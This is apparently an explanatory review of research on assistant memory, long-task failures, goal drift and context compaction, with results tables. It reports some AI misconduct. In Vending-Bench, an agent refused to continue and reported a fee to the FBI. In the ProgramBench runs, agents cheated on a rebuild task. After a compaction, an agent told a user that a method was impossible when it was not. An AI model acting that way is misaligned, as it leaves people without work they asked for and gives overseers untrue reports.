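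### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies either change how the notes appear in the prompt or include fewer of them. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on *PersistBench* with seven models. The paper's own method sorts the notes under headings such as health, work and money, and lets the sorting model add a heading when none fits. This method lowered leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points.

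The table combines their results with those of Pulipaka and colleagues, who tested a different set of models and had a separate language model choose the notes.

| Remedy | Leakage before | Leakage after | Useful notes missed before | Useful notes missed after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping notes by area of life | 56.2% | 47.4% | 23.3% | 20.7% | Hannoon and colleagues |
| Instruction to ignore notes unless strictly necessary | 56.2% | 28.1% | 23.3% | 31.6% | Hannoon and colleagues |
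| Longer instruction, refined automatically on failed cases | 56.2% | 56.2% | 23.3% | 19.4% | Hannoon and colleagues |
| Dropping notes with a similarity below 0.5 | 56.2% | 24.4% | 23.3% | 71.3% | Hannoon and colleagues |
| Separate model that picks relevant notes | 50% | 31% | 19% | 27% | Pulipaka and colleagues |

Grouping is the only remedy here that reduced both kinds of error, but nearly half of the leakage tests still failed. Grouping helped least when a note belonged to more than one area of life. Sorting the notes for 500 users cost just $0.35 to $6.11, depending on the model, and the developer has to do it only once per user. Hannoon and colleagues point out that real users may accumulate hundreds of notes, far more than the 16 in their largest prompts.

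The strict instruction halved leakage but led to more missed notes. A gentler reminder to judge whether each preference applied made no difference on the test by Feng and colleagues. On cases that had gone wrong in a commercial assistant, the same reminder cut the share of preferences that the model handled correctly from 55% to 24%. Instructions seem to be better at changing how readily a model uses its notes than at helping it pick out the relevant ones.

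Sycophancy is harder to reduce. Grouping lowered it only from 96.5% to about 95%, and having a separate model pick the notes barely changed it. Pulipaka and colleagues reduced it from 88% to 14% by admitting only notes with a similarity of at least 0.6, but the models then failed 97% of the tests in which they needed their notes.

A better filter could avoid part of this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to reduce the influence of the parts of a note's embedding that wrongly make it look relevant to a request. With GPT-4o-mini in OpenClaw, leakage fell from 27.0% to 3.5%, and the score on a general memory test rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. The filter adds almost no delay.

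Feng and colleagues had the model list what the user might want before answering, predict how the user would have worded each possible request, and compare those wordings with the real one. For example, if Priya wanted ideas for a weekend away that suited her dislike of flying, she might have mentioned trains. On the failed cases from the commercial assistant, this method raised the share of preferences handled correctly from 55% to 83%, but it adds several reasoning steps to every reply.

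### What users prefer

All these remedies rely on a researcher's or a model's idea of when a personal detail belongs in an answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses judgements from users instead. Participants took questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two replies from the same model, one written with nine of their personal notes and one without. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. The analysis covers 821 judgements from 87 people.

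| Instruction to the model | Preferred the reply with memory | Preferred the reply without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use notes only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use notes where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use notes whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Memory gave no clear advantage even under the most cautious instruction, and pushing the model to use it made the results worse. The results varied by model. Under the middle instruction, people preferred Opus 5's replies with memory by 48% to 37%, but Gemini's replies without it by 60% to 31%. The researchers chose questions where memory had changed the answer a lot, so the figures do not describe everyday use, where the two replies may often be nearly the same.

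Automatic judges chose the replies with memory much more often than the participants did. Training an assistant to score well with such a judge could therefore make over-personalisation worse.

As an alternative, the researchers built a reward model, a program that predicts which of two replies a person will prefer. It scores each reply on features such as whether the notes are relevant and whether the reply makes unwarranted assumptions about the user, and it learns how much weight to give each feature from the participants' choices. On 291 pairs where people had a strong preference, it predicted the choice 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked directly.

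A developer could use these predictions to train an assistant, but would need human judgements to keep the reward model accurate, and those judgements are not very stable. When ten participants rated the same pairs again three days later, they favoured the same reply only 68% of the time.

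## Why do models lose track of a single long task?

Suppose a landlord asks an agent to renew forty leases one after another, checking each rent, writing to each tenant and never changing a deposit. The request is short, but by the thirtieth lease the context holds hundreds of the agent's own messages and actions. If the agent then changes a deposit, the length of the context is only one possible reason. A small chance of error at every step could also explain it, as could an early mistake that later steps relied on. In the experiments that best separate these causes, accumulated errors and the model's own history did more harm than context length, but most of those experiments used short contexts.

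### What the failures look like

In spring 2025 the independent developer Joel Zhang had Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Pokémon Blue* on a livestream. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. Google calls the observation anecdotal. The agent still finished the game twice, first in 813 hours while Zhang was adjusting the software around it, then in 406.5 hours after he had stopped. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes coding agents that similarly reread files and repeat failed tool calls as a conversation grows.

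*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes an early mistake that grew. Agents ran a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent treated an order as delivered on the morning of its delivery date, although goods could arrive later in the day. When restocking failed, the agent announced that the business had closed, reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and refused to carry on. A person could have recovered by waiting for the email confirming that the goods had arrived. Some of Sonnet's other runs went very well, and its average final worth was $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task.

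The worst run by o3-mini began with the same misunderstanding. The agent then stopped using the required format for tool calls and instead wrote, in ordinary sentences, that it was moving on to the next day. It made no working tool calls in the remaining 1,300 or so messages of the simulation.

Agents can also drift from their goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a portfolio of shares. In one version, the agents had instructions to maximise profits for a while and then return to their real goal, cutting the carbon emissions of the companies they held. After 16 rounds of seeking profit, GPT-4o mini often failed to switch back.

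### Small errors add up

An agent can fail a long task without losing focus. If it gets each step right with probability r, and a single error ruins the task, it completes H steps with probability r^H. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step finishes 100 steps only 37% of the time, even though its hundredth step is as reliable as its first. The probability of success falls to one half after ln(0.5) ÷ ln(r) steps.

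| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | practically 0% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in reliability matter more than they seem to. A rise from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long.

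The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that the agent never repairs a mistake, but real agents do repair some. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay based on experience at METR, a group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, reports that agents' failure rate falls as a task proceeds. If agents grew more confused as they worked, the rate would tend to rise. But the rate could fall even if no agent became more reliable, because agents fail the hard tasks early and the remaining runs are mostly on easier ones.

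The essay also suggests reasons long tasks may be harder from the start. Work that takes a person eight hours tends to have vaguer goals than work that takes a minute. It may require more specialised knowledge, and the agent has to decide how to divide its time between approaches. None of this depends on context length, so failure on long tasks is not in itself evidence of context rot.

### Errors that lead to more errors

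Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

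Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Compounding cannot explain this, because Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so an old error did not count twice. Two possible causes remained: the growing context and the errors in it. To separate them, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, kept the number of turns the same in every version, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

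When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is consistent with an effect of length. The much larger Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B stayed nearly perfect. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell for the large models too. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and it resembles the way models continue other patterns in their context.

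Self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones, did not appear in the thinking versions of Qwen3. They were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct results more than likely continuations, or because the software removed their old thinking from the history, so they worked out each turn afresh. Asking non-thinking models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Leading models now usually think before they answer, so self-conditioning in this simple form may matter less than in 2025.

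Thinking also let models carry out far more steps in one reply. When Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Self-conditioning is harder to identify in realistic work, because an agent may repeat a mistake that is already in its history but may also lack the skill to do better. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent tests and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistance, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game.

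### Wrong turns in short conversations

Earlier answers can do harm even in a short conversation. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one school math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The simulated user first asks only how long it will take before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and supplies the numbers later.

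When models received an instruction one piece at a time, they scored 39% lower on average than when they received it whole, across 15 models and six kinds of task. Splitting the instruction lost little information, because models given all the pieces together in a list kept 95% of the score they got with the whole instruction. With the pieces spread out, the models' best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled. They tended to propose full answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those answers when new facts arrived.

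In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, performance dropped as soon as the user split the instruction into two pieces. Length can hardly explain a failure in a two-turn conversation. In another experiment, the user revealed the pieces one at a time, then repeated all of them in a final message. This experiment shows more directly that the earlier exchange harmed performance.

| Model | Complete instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece per turn | One piece per turn, then a full recap |
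|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

The recap and the list both contain everything the model needs, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap than with the list alone, and GPT-4o mini scored 18 points lower. The main difference was the conversation before the recap. When a chat has gone wrong, a user may therefore do better to start a new one with the full request than to keep correcting the old one.

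The two thinking models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. In the adding task, by contrast, each turn gave the model all the new information it needed, so it didn't have to guess.

### Drifting from the goal

In the share-trading experiment, drift increased as the agents spent longer seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least. In 240 runs, it never bought the wrong shares after the switch, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 rounds and filled more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few shares left over from that phase.

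A longer profit phase adds both text and examples of the agent pursuing profit. To separate these effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole phase with one token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower on nearly every measure and rose only slightly with length. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of these replies. They conclude that agents drift mainly because they copy patterns from their history, though they consider this evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies random strings stops trading altogether, which is different from pursuing the wrong goal.

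Newer models are harder to push off course but can still inherit another model's drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents to maximise profits and sent them emails and news that favoured cutting emissions. Every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. A developer who starts a job with a cheap model and switches to a better one partway through could run into the same problem.

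Unclear instructions explain some of the apparent drift. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares the fund already held. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the opening instructions after 15 steps without announcing it, a change that a person might also miss. Sonnet 4.5 kept following the old goal when thinking was off but usually switched to the new one when thinking was on.

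### Steps or length?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* describes the largest attempt to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. Its author, Shubhra Mittal, an engineer at Microsoft AI, analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of task. In three, the model carried out a series of operations, such as changes to account balances or edits to a short string. In the fourth, an agent followed a hidden chain of links by inspecting one item at a time.

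Success mostly fell as the formula r^H predicts, where r is the reliability of each step and H is the number of steps. This formula fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But r fell during long runs, with average accuracy per step dropping from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The hidden-chain task allows a simple check of whether r is constant, because success at 16 steps would then be the square of success at eight.

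| Model | Success at 8 steps | Expected at 16 steps | Observed at 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |

All of the published success rates for this task are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs. With so few runs, chance could explain DeepSeek-V3's shortfall, but it is unlikely to explain the other two. Something made the later steps harder, so a constant error rate does not fully account for the results.

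To test whether length was responsible, Mittal ran the other three kinds of task under three conditions. In the ordinary condition, the model received one operation per turn and saw its full history. In the shortened condition, it saw only recent turns and a carried-over record of the current state. In the paper's "padded" condition, it received all the operations in one message, with no filler.

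Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 in the ordinary condition (with the full history), 0.69 with the shortened history and 0.40 with a single message. Starting from a 50% success rate, one doubling would lower success to 39% with the full history and to 33% with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline.

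The experiment does not establish the second half of that conclusion, because none of the conditions added text while keeping the number of steps fixed. The contexts were also very short. Mittal gives no token counts, but these runs had at most 32 steps. In Serval's ledger test, a similar task, the prompt held about 5,900 tokens at step 100, or 59 per step. At that rate, 32 steps would take about 1,900 tokens, and even three times as much text would stay below 6,000. We can therefore infer little from these results about an agent with 100,000 tokens of history.

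The experiment also used old models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and several small open models, none of which was a leading model in 2026. The paper's projections for well-known benchmarks do not follow from its own formula, so they are unreliable. Still, the experiment shows that adding dependent steps can make a model fail a task even when the context is tiny.

The shortened history may have done harm because it removed the agent's own earlier work. An agent that can't see what it has already tried may well try it again. In *DeLoop* (2026), which tested Qwen3-8B on 300 agent tasks, the model got stuck in a loop in 29% of tasks with its full history, 57% when the software replaced older text with a rolling summary, and 65% when the software cut the older text. Its success rate fell from 32% with the full history to 25% with the summary and 18% with the cut. Cutting the history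 didn't save tokens, because the extra steps raised the average total per task from about 24,000 to 35,000.

Too much history may also lead to repetition, as in the Pokémon run, and in some experiments agents did better with less history. In the adding task, Gemma 3 12B improved when it was given only its most recent turns, since the task required only the latest total. In *Vending-Bench*, which tested memory limits of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory, but there were only five runs per setting and results varied widely.

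Backlund and Petersson also checked whether their agents failed when memory filled up. In the main experiment, an agent could see at most the last 30,000 tokens of its history. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after it reached that limit, and across nine models the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. A growing context therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since Sonnet's context had stopped growing long before its sales ended. A full memory could still have contributed, because it is also a long context. These models are from early 2025 or before, and according to *AutoVend* (2026), a later version of the test covers a full simulated year.

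### Long histories on the web

*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) covers agents that needed information from earlier in their browsing history. When the researchers inserted unrelated tasks into that history, success rates dropped from 40–50% to below 10% in the worst cases. In the most extreme failure, the agent lost track of its original task and ended the run as if the last inserted task were the real one.

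The inserted tasks lengthened the history, but they were also strong distractors, because an old instruction looks much like a current one. The mix of failures showed no clear trend with length. Albayaydh and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to lost objectives and repetitive loops. But for Llama 4, loops accounted for 21% of runs, while 40% were still making progress when they reached the step limit. A higher limit might have let some of those finish.

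### Search agents that give up

The best evidence from newer models comes from agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web or a large collection of documents. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four large open models, including GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5-397B, with context windows of about 200,000 tokens or more. Many runs ended long before the window was full, because the agent either gave up or gave a wrong answer that it was unsure of. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, 58% of GLM-4.7's runs and 53% of Qwen3.5's ended in one of these ways.

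Some questions were too hard, but the agents also sometimes gave up early on questions that the same model answered correctly in most of its other attempts.

The researchers had another model label each step as "struggle" if it involved repeated failure or no progress. Among GLM-4.7's runs of similar length on one test, those with more struggling generally ended inconclusively more often. The same was generally true of longer runs when the amount of struggling was similar. This suggests that failed searches and length both matter, but the comparison does not fully rule out question difficulty as the explanation, since harder questions produce both more failed searches and longer runs.

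Telling the agents to keep searching made almost no difference, lowering GLM-4.7's rate of inconclusive endings on BrowseComp from 58.2% to 57.8%. "Inconclusive" means that the agent gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer. Changing the context had a much larger effect. Xia and colleagues tried seven methods, and the table gives BrowseComp results for five. The other two also made summaries, but at different moments, and gave similar results. In the table, "no answer" means that the agent ran out of turns or room.

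| Method | Qwen3.5 correct | Qwen3.5 inconclusive | Qwen3.5 no answer | GLM-4.7 correct | GLM-4.7 inconclusive | GLM-4.7 no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 33.8% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 49.0% | 1.4% | 41.6% |
| At 32,000 tokens, discard all tool results but the last | 44.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 46.0% | 33.6% | 10.2% |
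| Keep results from the last three turns | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 42.0% | 39.0% | 5.8% |
| Keep the last three and summarise at 32,000 tokens | 48.2% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 44.6% | 31.0% | 12.8% |
| Give subtasks to separate agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 44.0% | 3.8% | 42.6% |

Every method improved accuracy on this test, but the agents also made more tool calls. Qwen3.5 went from 22 calls per question to between 41 and 58, and GLM-4.7 from 28 to between 46 and 66, so some of the gain may come from the extra searching that a cleaner context allowed. Many runs that would have ended inconclusively instead reached the limit of 100 turns without an answer.

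Reducing how often the agents gave up was easier than improving their accuracy. When Qwen3.5 summarised its history at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000, inconclusive endings fell from 20.2% to 2.4%, but accuracy was nearly the same, at 46.6% and 45.0%. The best method also depended on the model. Using separate agents gave Qwen3.5 its highest average over three tests, but GLM-4.7 its lowest average of the seven methods.

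Xia and colleagues found another remedy that does not change the context. They ran each question eight times, discarded the runs in which the agent gave up or sounded unsure, and took the most common remaining answer. Compared with a vote among all eight runs, this raised average accuracy over the three tests from 64.9% to 69.4% for Qwen3.5 and from 64.0% to 66.6% for GLM-4.7.

### Harm from small additions

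Even a small amount of extra text can disrupt a long task. Qwen3-8B made no numbering errors in the basic ledger test. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each record, the numbering failed in all 20 runs, and again in all 20 on a second machine. At step 100, the typical prompt was only 14% longer than in the basic test. Each block disappeared from the history after its turn, so the blocks did not accumulate.

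The irrelevant text disrupted the model's numbering, probably because the model had to carry the number forward from its own previous reply. It had no detectable effect on how well the model processed the current record, which involved copying a code and adding two numbers.

Text that Serval added to help the model also caused errors. A list of the codes that had already appeared reduced errors in spotting repeats, but it broke the numbering in all 20 runs. Restating the instructions is common advice for keeping a model on track, but it made this small model, run without thinking, perform worse. When Serval repeated the rules before every record, the model made errors in spotting repeats within the first 25 steps of every run.

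A short, exact reminder of the last correct number worked much better. With the irrelevant text still in place, the numbering failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none of the 20 runs with it. But a separate program had to supply the correct number. A developer can arrange that for a count of finished leases, but not so easily for a judgement about whether a negotiation is going well.

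### How long a task can models finish?

Researchers often measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Albayaydh and colleagues cite METR's results from March 2025, when leading models succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks of more than four hours. The task length at which models succeeded half the time had been doubling about every seven months. Arike and colleagues put the length of tasks that agents could then solve at about one hour. At that rate, three more doublings would bring it to eight hours by December 2026. By late 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

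If the number of steps grows in proportion to the time a task takes a person, the compounding formula implies that models now leave about one eighth as many uncorrected errors per step as in early 2025. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* cautions against assuming that proportion. An agent can lower this rate either by making fewer errors or by catching more of them. Even the one-hour tasks of 2025 could require a model to write millions of tokens, so a task that takes a person a whole day can easily overflow a million-token window.

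## Does a shorter context restore focus?

Agents often do as well with a short context as with a long one, and sometimes better, if they can retrieve what they need from files or a search. Shortening the context does harm when it removes information that exists nowhere else, such as an instruction from the user or the reason for a decision.

### Ways to shorten a context

Suppose the landlord's agent has renewed thirty of the forty leases and its history has reached 200,000 tokens. The simplest remedy is for the landlord or the agent to write a brief that gives the request, the rules, the finished leases and the remaining ones, then start a new conversation with only that brief.

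Compaction automates this. After every turn, the software checks whether the context has passed a length threshold. If it has, the software instructs the model to stop work and write a summary, then discards the history and starts a new context from the summary. In *RECAP* (2026), the software instructs the model to write a handoff to "another agent that will resume the original task", covering progress, decisions, constraints, next steps and essential data. The software also keeps the original request and the agent's latest action. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes a variant called context folding, which keeps every turn since the agent last wrote a note.

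Software can also delete old tool results without asking the model for a summary. The history still shows that the agent opened lease 12, but a short placeholder replaces the twenty pages of text. The agent can reopen the lease if it needs the text again.

Selective reading keeps most of the text out of the context from the start. The leases stay in files, and the model gets a list of file names and search commands. It might search for "notice", find a match on line 412 and read the twenty lines around it.

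Finally, the main agent can hand a subtask to a separate instance of the model. That instance reads one lease in its own context and returns two sentences, so the other twenty pages never enter the main agent's context.

Summaries can leave out details the agent later needs, a risk that the other methods mostly avoid. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the agent has to write the summary before it knows what later steps will require. Each new summary also builds on the previous one, so the agent can't recover a lost detail unless it finds it again elsewhere.

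Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia tried several kinds of summary and reported that the most useful were briefs for the remaining work rather than faithful histories. These contained a nearly exact copy of the request, the agent's current activity and next steps, a plan, the conditions for calling the task finished, and pointers to any files the agent would need. The researchers also instructed the model to include failed approaches and to separate what it had observed from what it only suspected.

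### One coding task through a compaction

*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a real coding session in which compaction changed the agent's judgment. A simulated user complained that text copied from Pi, a terminal program, had stray line breaks and spaces. The user asked the agent to find the cause, fix one case with an extension, and report anything an extension could not do.

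The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, investigated for 333 entries and found that an extension could intercept the program's own copy function and clean the text before it reached the clipboard. In its private reasoning, it decided to write that extension, but the context filled up before the agent had written any of it.

The compaction tool in that session kept a shortened version of the user's request, a list of files, a few commands and the most recent work. The agent's test files were still on disk, but the new context contained none of the agent's reasoning, including its decision. The agent then built a workaround and told the user that the copy function could not be intercepted. It found the right method again only after the user objected.

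To see how much the compaction method mattered, Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before the compaction and counted how often the agent went on to build what it had planned.

| What the agent had after that moment | Runs that carried out the plan |
|---|---|
| Full history | 15 of 15 |
| All messages and visible prose word for word, with a tool for searching the old record | 24 of 35 |
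| The same, but with the old reasoning removed from the searchable record | 40 of 70 |
| Pi's standard summary, written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| The shortened record from the original session | 12 of 35 |

The standard summary has a heading for key decisions, but Pi does not show the model its old reasoning when it writes the summary. To include a decision that appeared only in that reasoning, the model would have to infer it from the rest of the session. The agent's ordinary prose and actions evidently held some clues, because keeping them word for word helped even when the agent could not look up its reasoning.

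A stronger model did not solve the problem. GPT-6.1 Terra carried out the plan in none of 20 runs when it took over the session with the standard summary, compared with 14 of 20 when it had the prose word for word. Every one of its summaries wrongly described the unfinished work as a completed investigation that had found no way to intercept the copy function.

The percentages would probably be less extreme on other tasks. Woolford and Suzuki chose this session because compaction had derailed it, and the best-performing method is their own. Still, the agent kept to its plan every time it could see the full history, even though that history nearly filled a window of 176,128 tokens. In this case, the attempt to shorten the context caused the loss of focus.

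### Instructions disappear first

Summaries preserve some kinds of information much better than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which people had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. These figures rely on a language model's judgements, and using a different model raised the overall loss from 19% to 24.5%.

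In the ProgramBench runs, the request to rebuild a program included three rules against cheating. The instruction to summarise explicitly called for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary left out about one of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.9, and the thirtieth left out 2.65.

Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Salle and colleagues suggest that models drop prohibitions because, when writing a summary, they concentrate on what they need to continue, and they can continue without a prohibition. The lost rules do not explain why agents cheated in these runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

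A summary tends to lose instructions like the landlord's order never to change a deposit. A list of finished leases would probably survive, and the agent could rebuild it from the files if it didn't. Software can preserve the order by copying the original request into every new context, which *RECAP* does but Salle and colleagues did not. A rule the landlord adds partway through the job could still be lost, unless the software keeps all of the user's messages word for word.

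### Do long tasks need a long context?

In *You don't need long context*, Belcak and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long-horizon tasks, with the full history and with compaction at various thresholds. Compaction changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points for Opus 4.5 and between −3.3 and +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For each model, accuracy fell by more than two points in at most five of 22 comparisons.

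The table gives results for four of the six sets. The two SWE-bench sets contain real software problems, Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks, and FRAMES contains questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles.

| Test and model | Full history | Compaction at 36,000 tokens | Compaction at 12,000 tokens | Median length of full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 | 70.0% | 73.6% | 68.8% | 32,000 |
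| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 88.8% | 84.6% | 18,000 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 64.3% | 31,000 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3% | 80.0% | 77.7% | 21,000 |
| Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.5 | 47.2% | 50.6% | 48.3% | 27,000 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 88.8% | 85.4% | 17,000 |
| FRAMES, Opus 4.5 | 81.0% | 79.7% | 79.6% | 14,000 |
| FRAMES, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.2% | 88.7% | 87.1% | 10,000 |

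The last column weakens the paper's conclusion considerably. Across the five sets with published lengths, the median run without compaction reached only 7,000 to 32,000 tokens. At a threshold of 36,000, a typical run therefore finished without any compaction, so its result cannot show whether compaction is harmless. The experiment shows that agents can do these tasks with little context, but most of the tasks never produced a long context. A few runs reached 130,000 to 200,000 tokens, but the published averages combine them with the shorter runs.

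The 12,000 threshold is a better test because compaction happened in many more runs. Accuracy was usually a point or two lower than with the full history, but most of these differences are small enough to be chance. On Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks, one task is worth 1.1 points. On FRAMES, both models did worse at every threshold, which looks more systematic. However, all the comparisons for a model share one baseline, so a lucky baseline run would produce the same pattern.

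In the most extreme version, the agent took one action, updated a written description of the state of the task, and lost everything else before the next action. The context in a typical run peaked at only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. Opus 4.5 went from 70.0% to 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 47.2% to 51.8% on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 84.4% to 82.4% and from 87.6% to 84.3% on the same two benchmarks. This is the paper's strongest result, since every run with more than one action depended on the written description. It shows that a good description can replace most of the history on tasks like these.

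Compaction worked less well for weaker models. All five of the smaller open models scored lower on SWE-bench Verified with compaction at 12,000 tokens. Four lost between 3.6 and 13.4 points, and Qwen3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between compactions.

These coding tasks also suit compaction unusually well. The goal never changes, no user interrupts, and the agent's work stays on disk, so it can reread its files after compaction. Salle and colleagues criticize coding benchmarks in general for this, including their own. If a landlord changes the rules halfway through a task, the new rules aren't in any file the agent can reread.

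Compaction can lower the cost of serving a model without lowering the customer's bill. Belcak and colleagues measured the speed of three open models and calculated that serving a 256,000-token window costs 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token as serving a 16,000-token one. From this they estimate that compaction cuts the cost of long tasks by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8, assuming that developers charge less for short windows. At actual list prices, compaction at 12,000 tokens lowered the bill for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified from $420 to $313 but raised the bill for GPT-5.6 Sol from $168 to $203.

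### Reading only the relevant parts

The gains were much larger on tasks with long inputs. In the seven tests by Belcak and colleagues, letting the model search the text instead of giving it the whole text changed accuracy by −0.4 to +40 points for Opus 4.5 and by +1.0 to +30.9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 40-point gain was on the needle test, where some inputs were too long for Opus's context window.

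The shorter context may not have caused these gains, because the models that searched also had tools that the others lacked. A search command checks every line of a file, however much irrelevant text the file contains. Searching raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on RULER by 30.9 points and its share of perfect answers on Counting-Stars by 4.6 points. A model with the whole text in its context might have gained just as much from the same search command, but the researchers did not test that.

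On LOONG, a set of 1,600 questions about financial reports, legal cases and academic papers, the agents also wrote far more when they searched. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of perfect answers rose from 44.4% with the full documents to 53.0% with search, but its output rose from fewer than 100 tokens per question to about 3,900. Opus 4.5 shows the same pattern, with about 190 tokens given the full documents and 3,250 with search. The extra reasoning could account for much of the improvement.

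Selective reading works only if the answer depends on a small part of the text. Salle and colleagues cite a result by Alex Zhang and colleagues in which a GPT-5 agent that used compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, where it had to find a few facts in a large collection, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line. GPT-5's trouble with searching the *Critical Role* transcripts is consistent with this.

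That still doesn't prove that such tasks require a long context. Zhang and colleagues got better results than the compaction agent by keeping the text outside the context. Their method inspects the text with code and sends pieces of it to further copies of the model. A program can read all forty leases one at a time and keep an exact tally.

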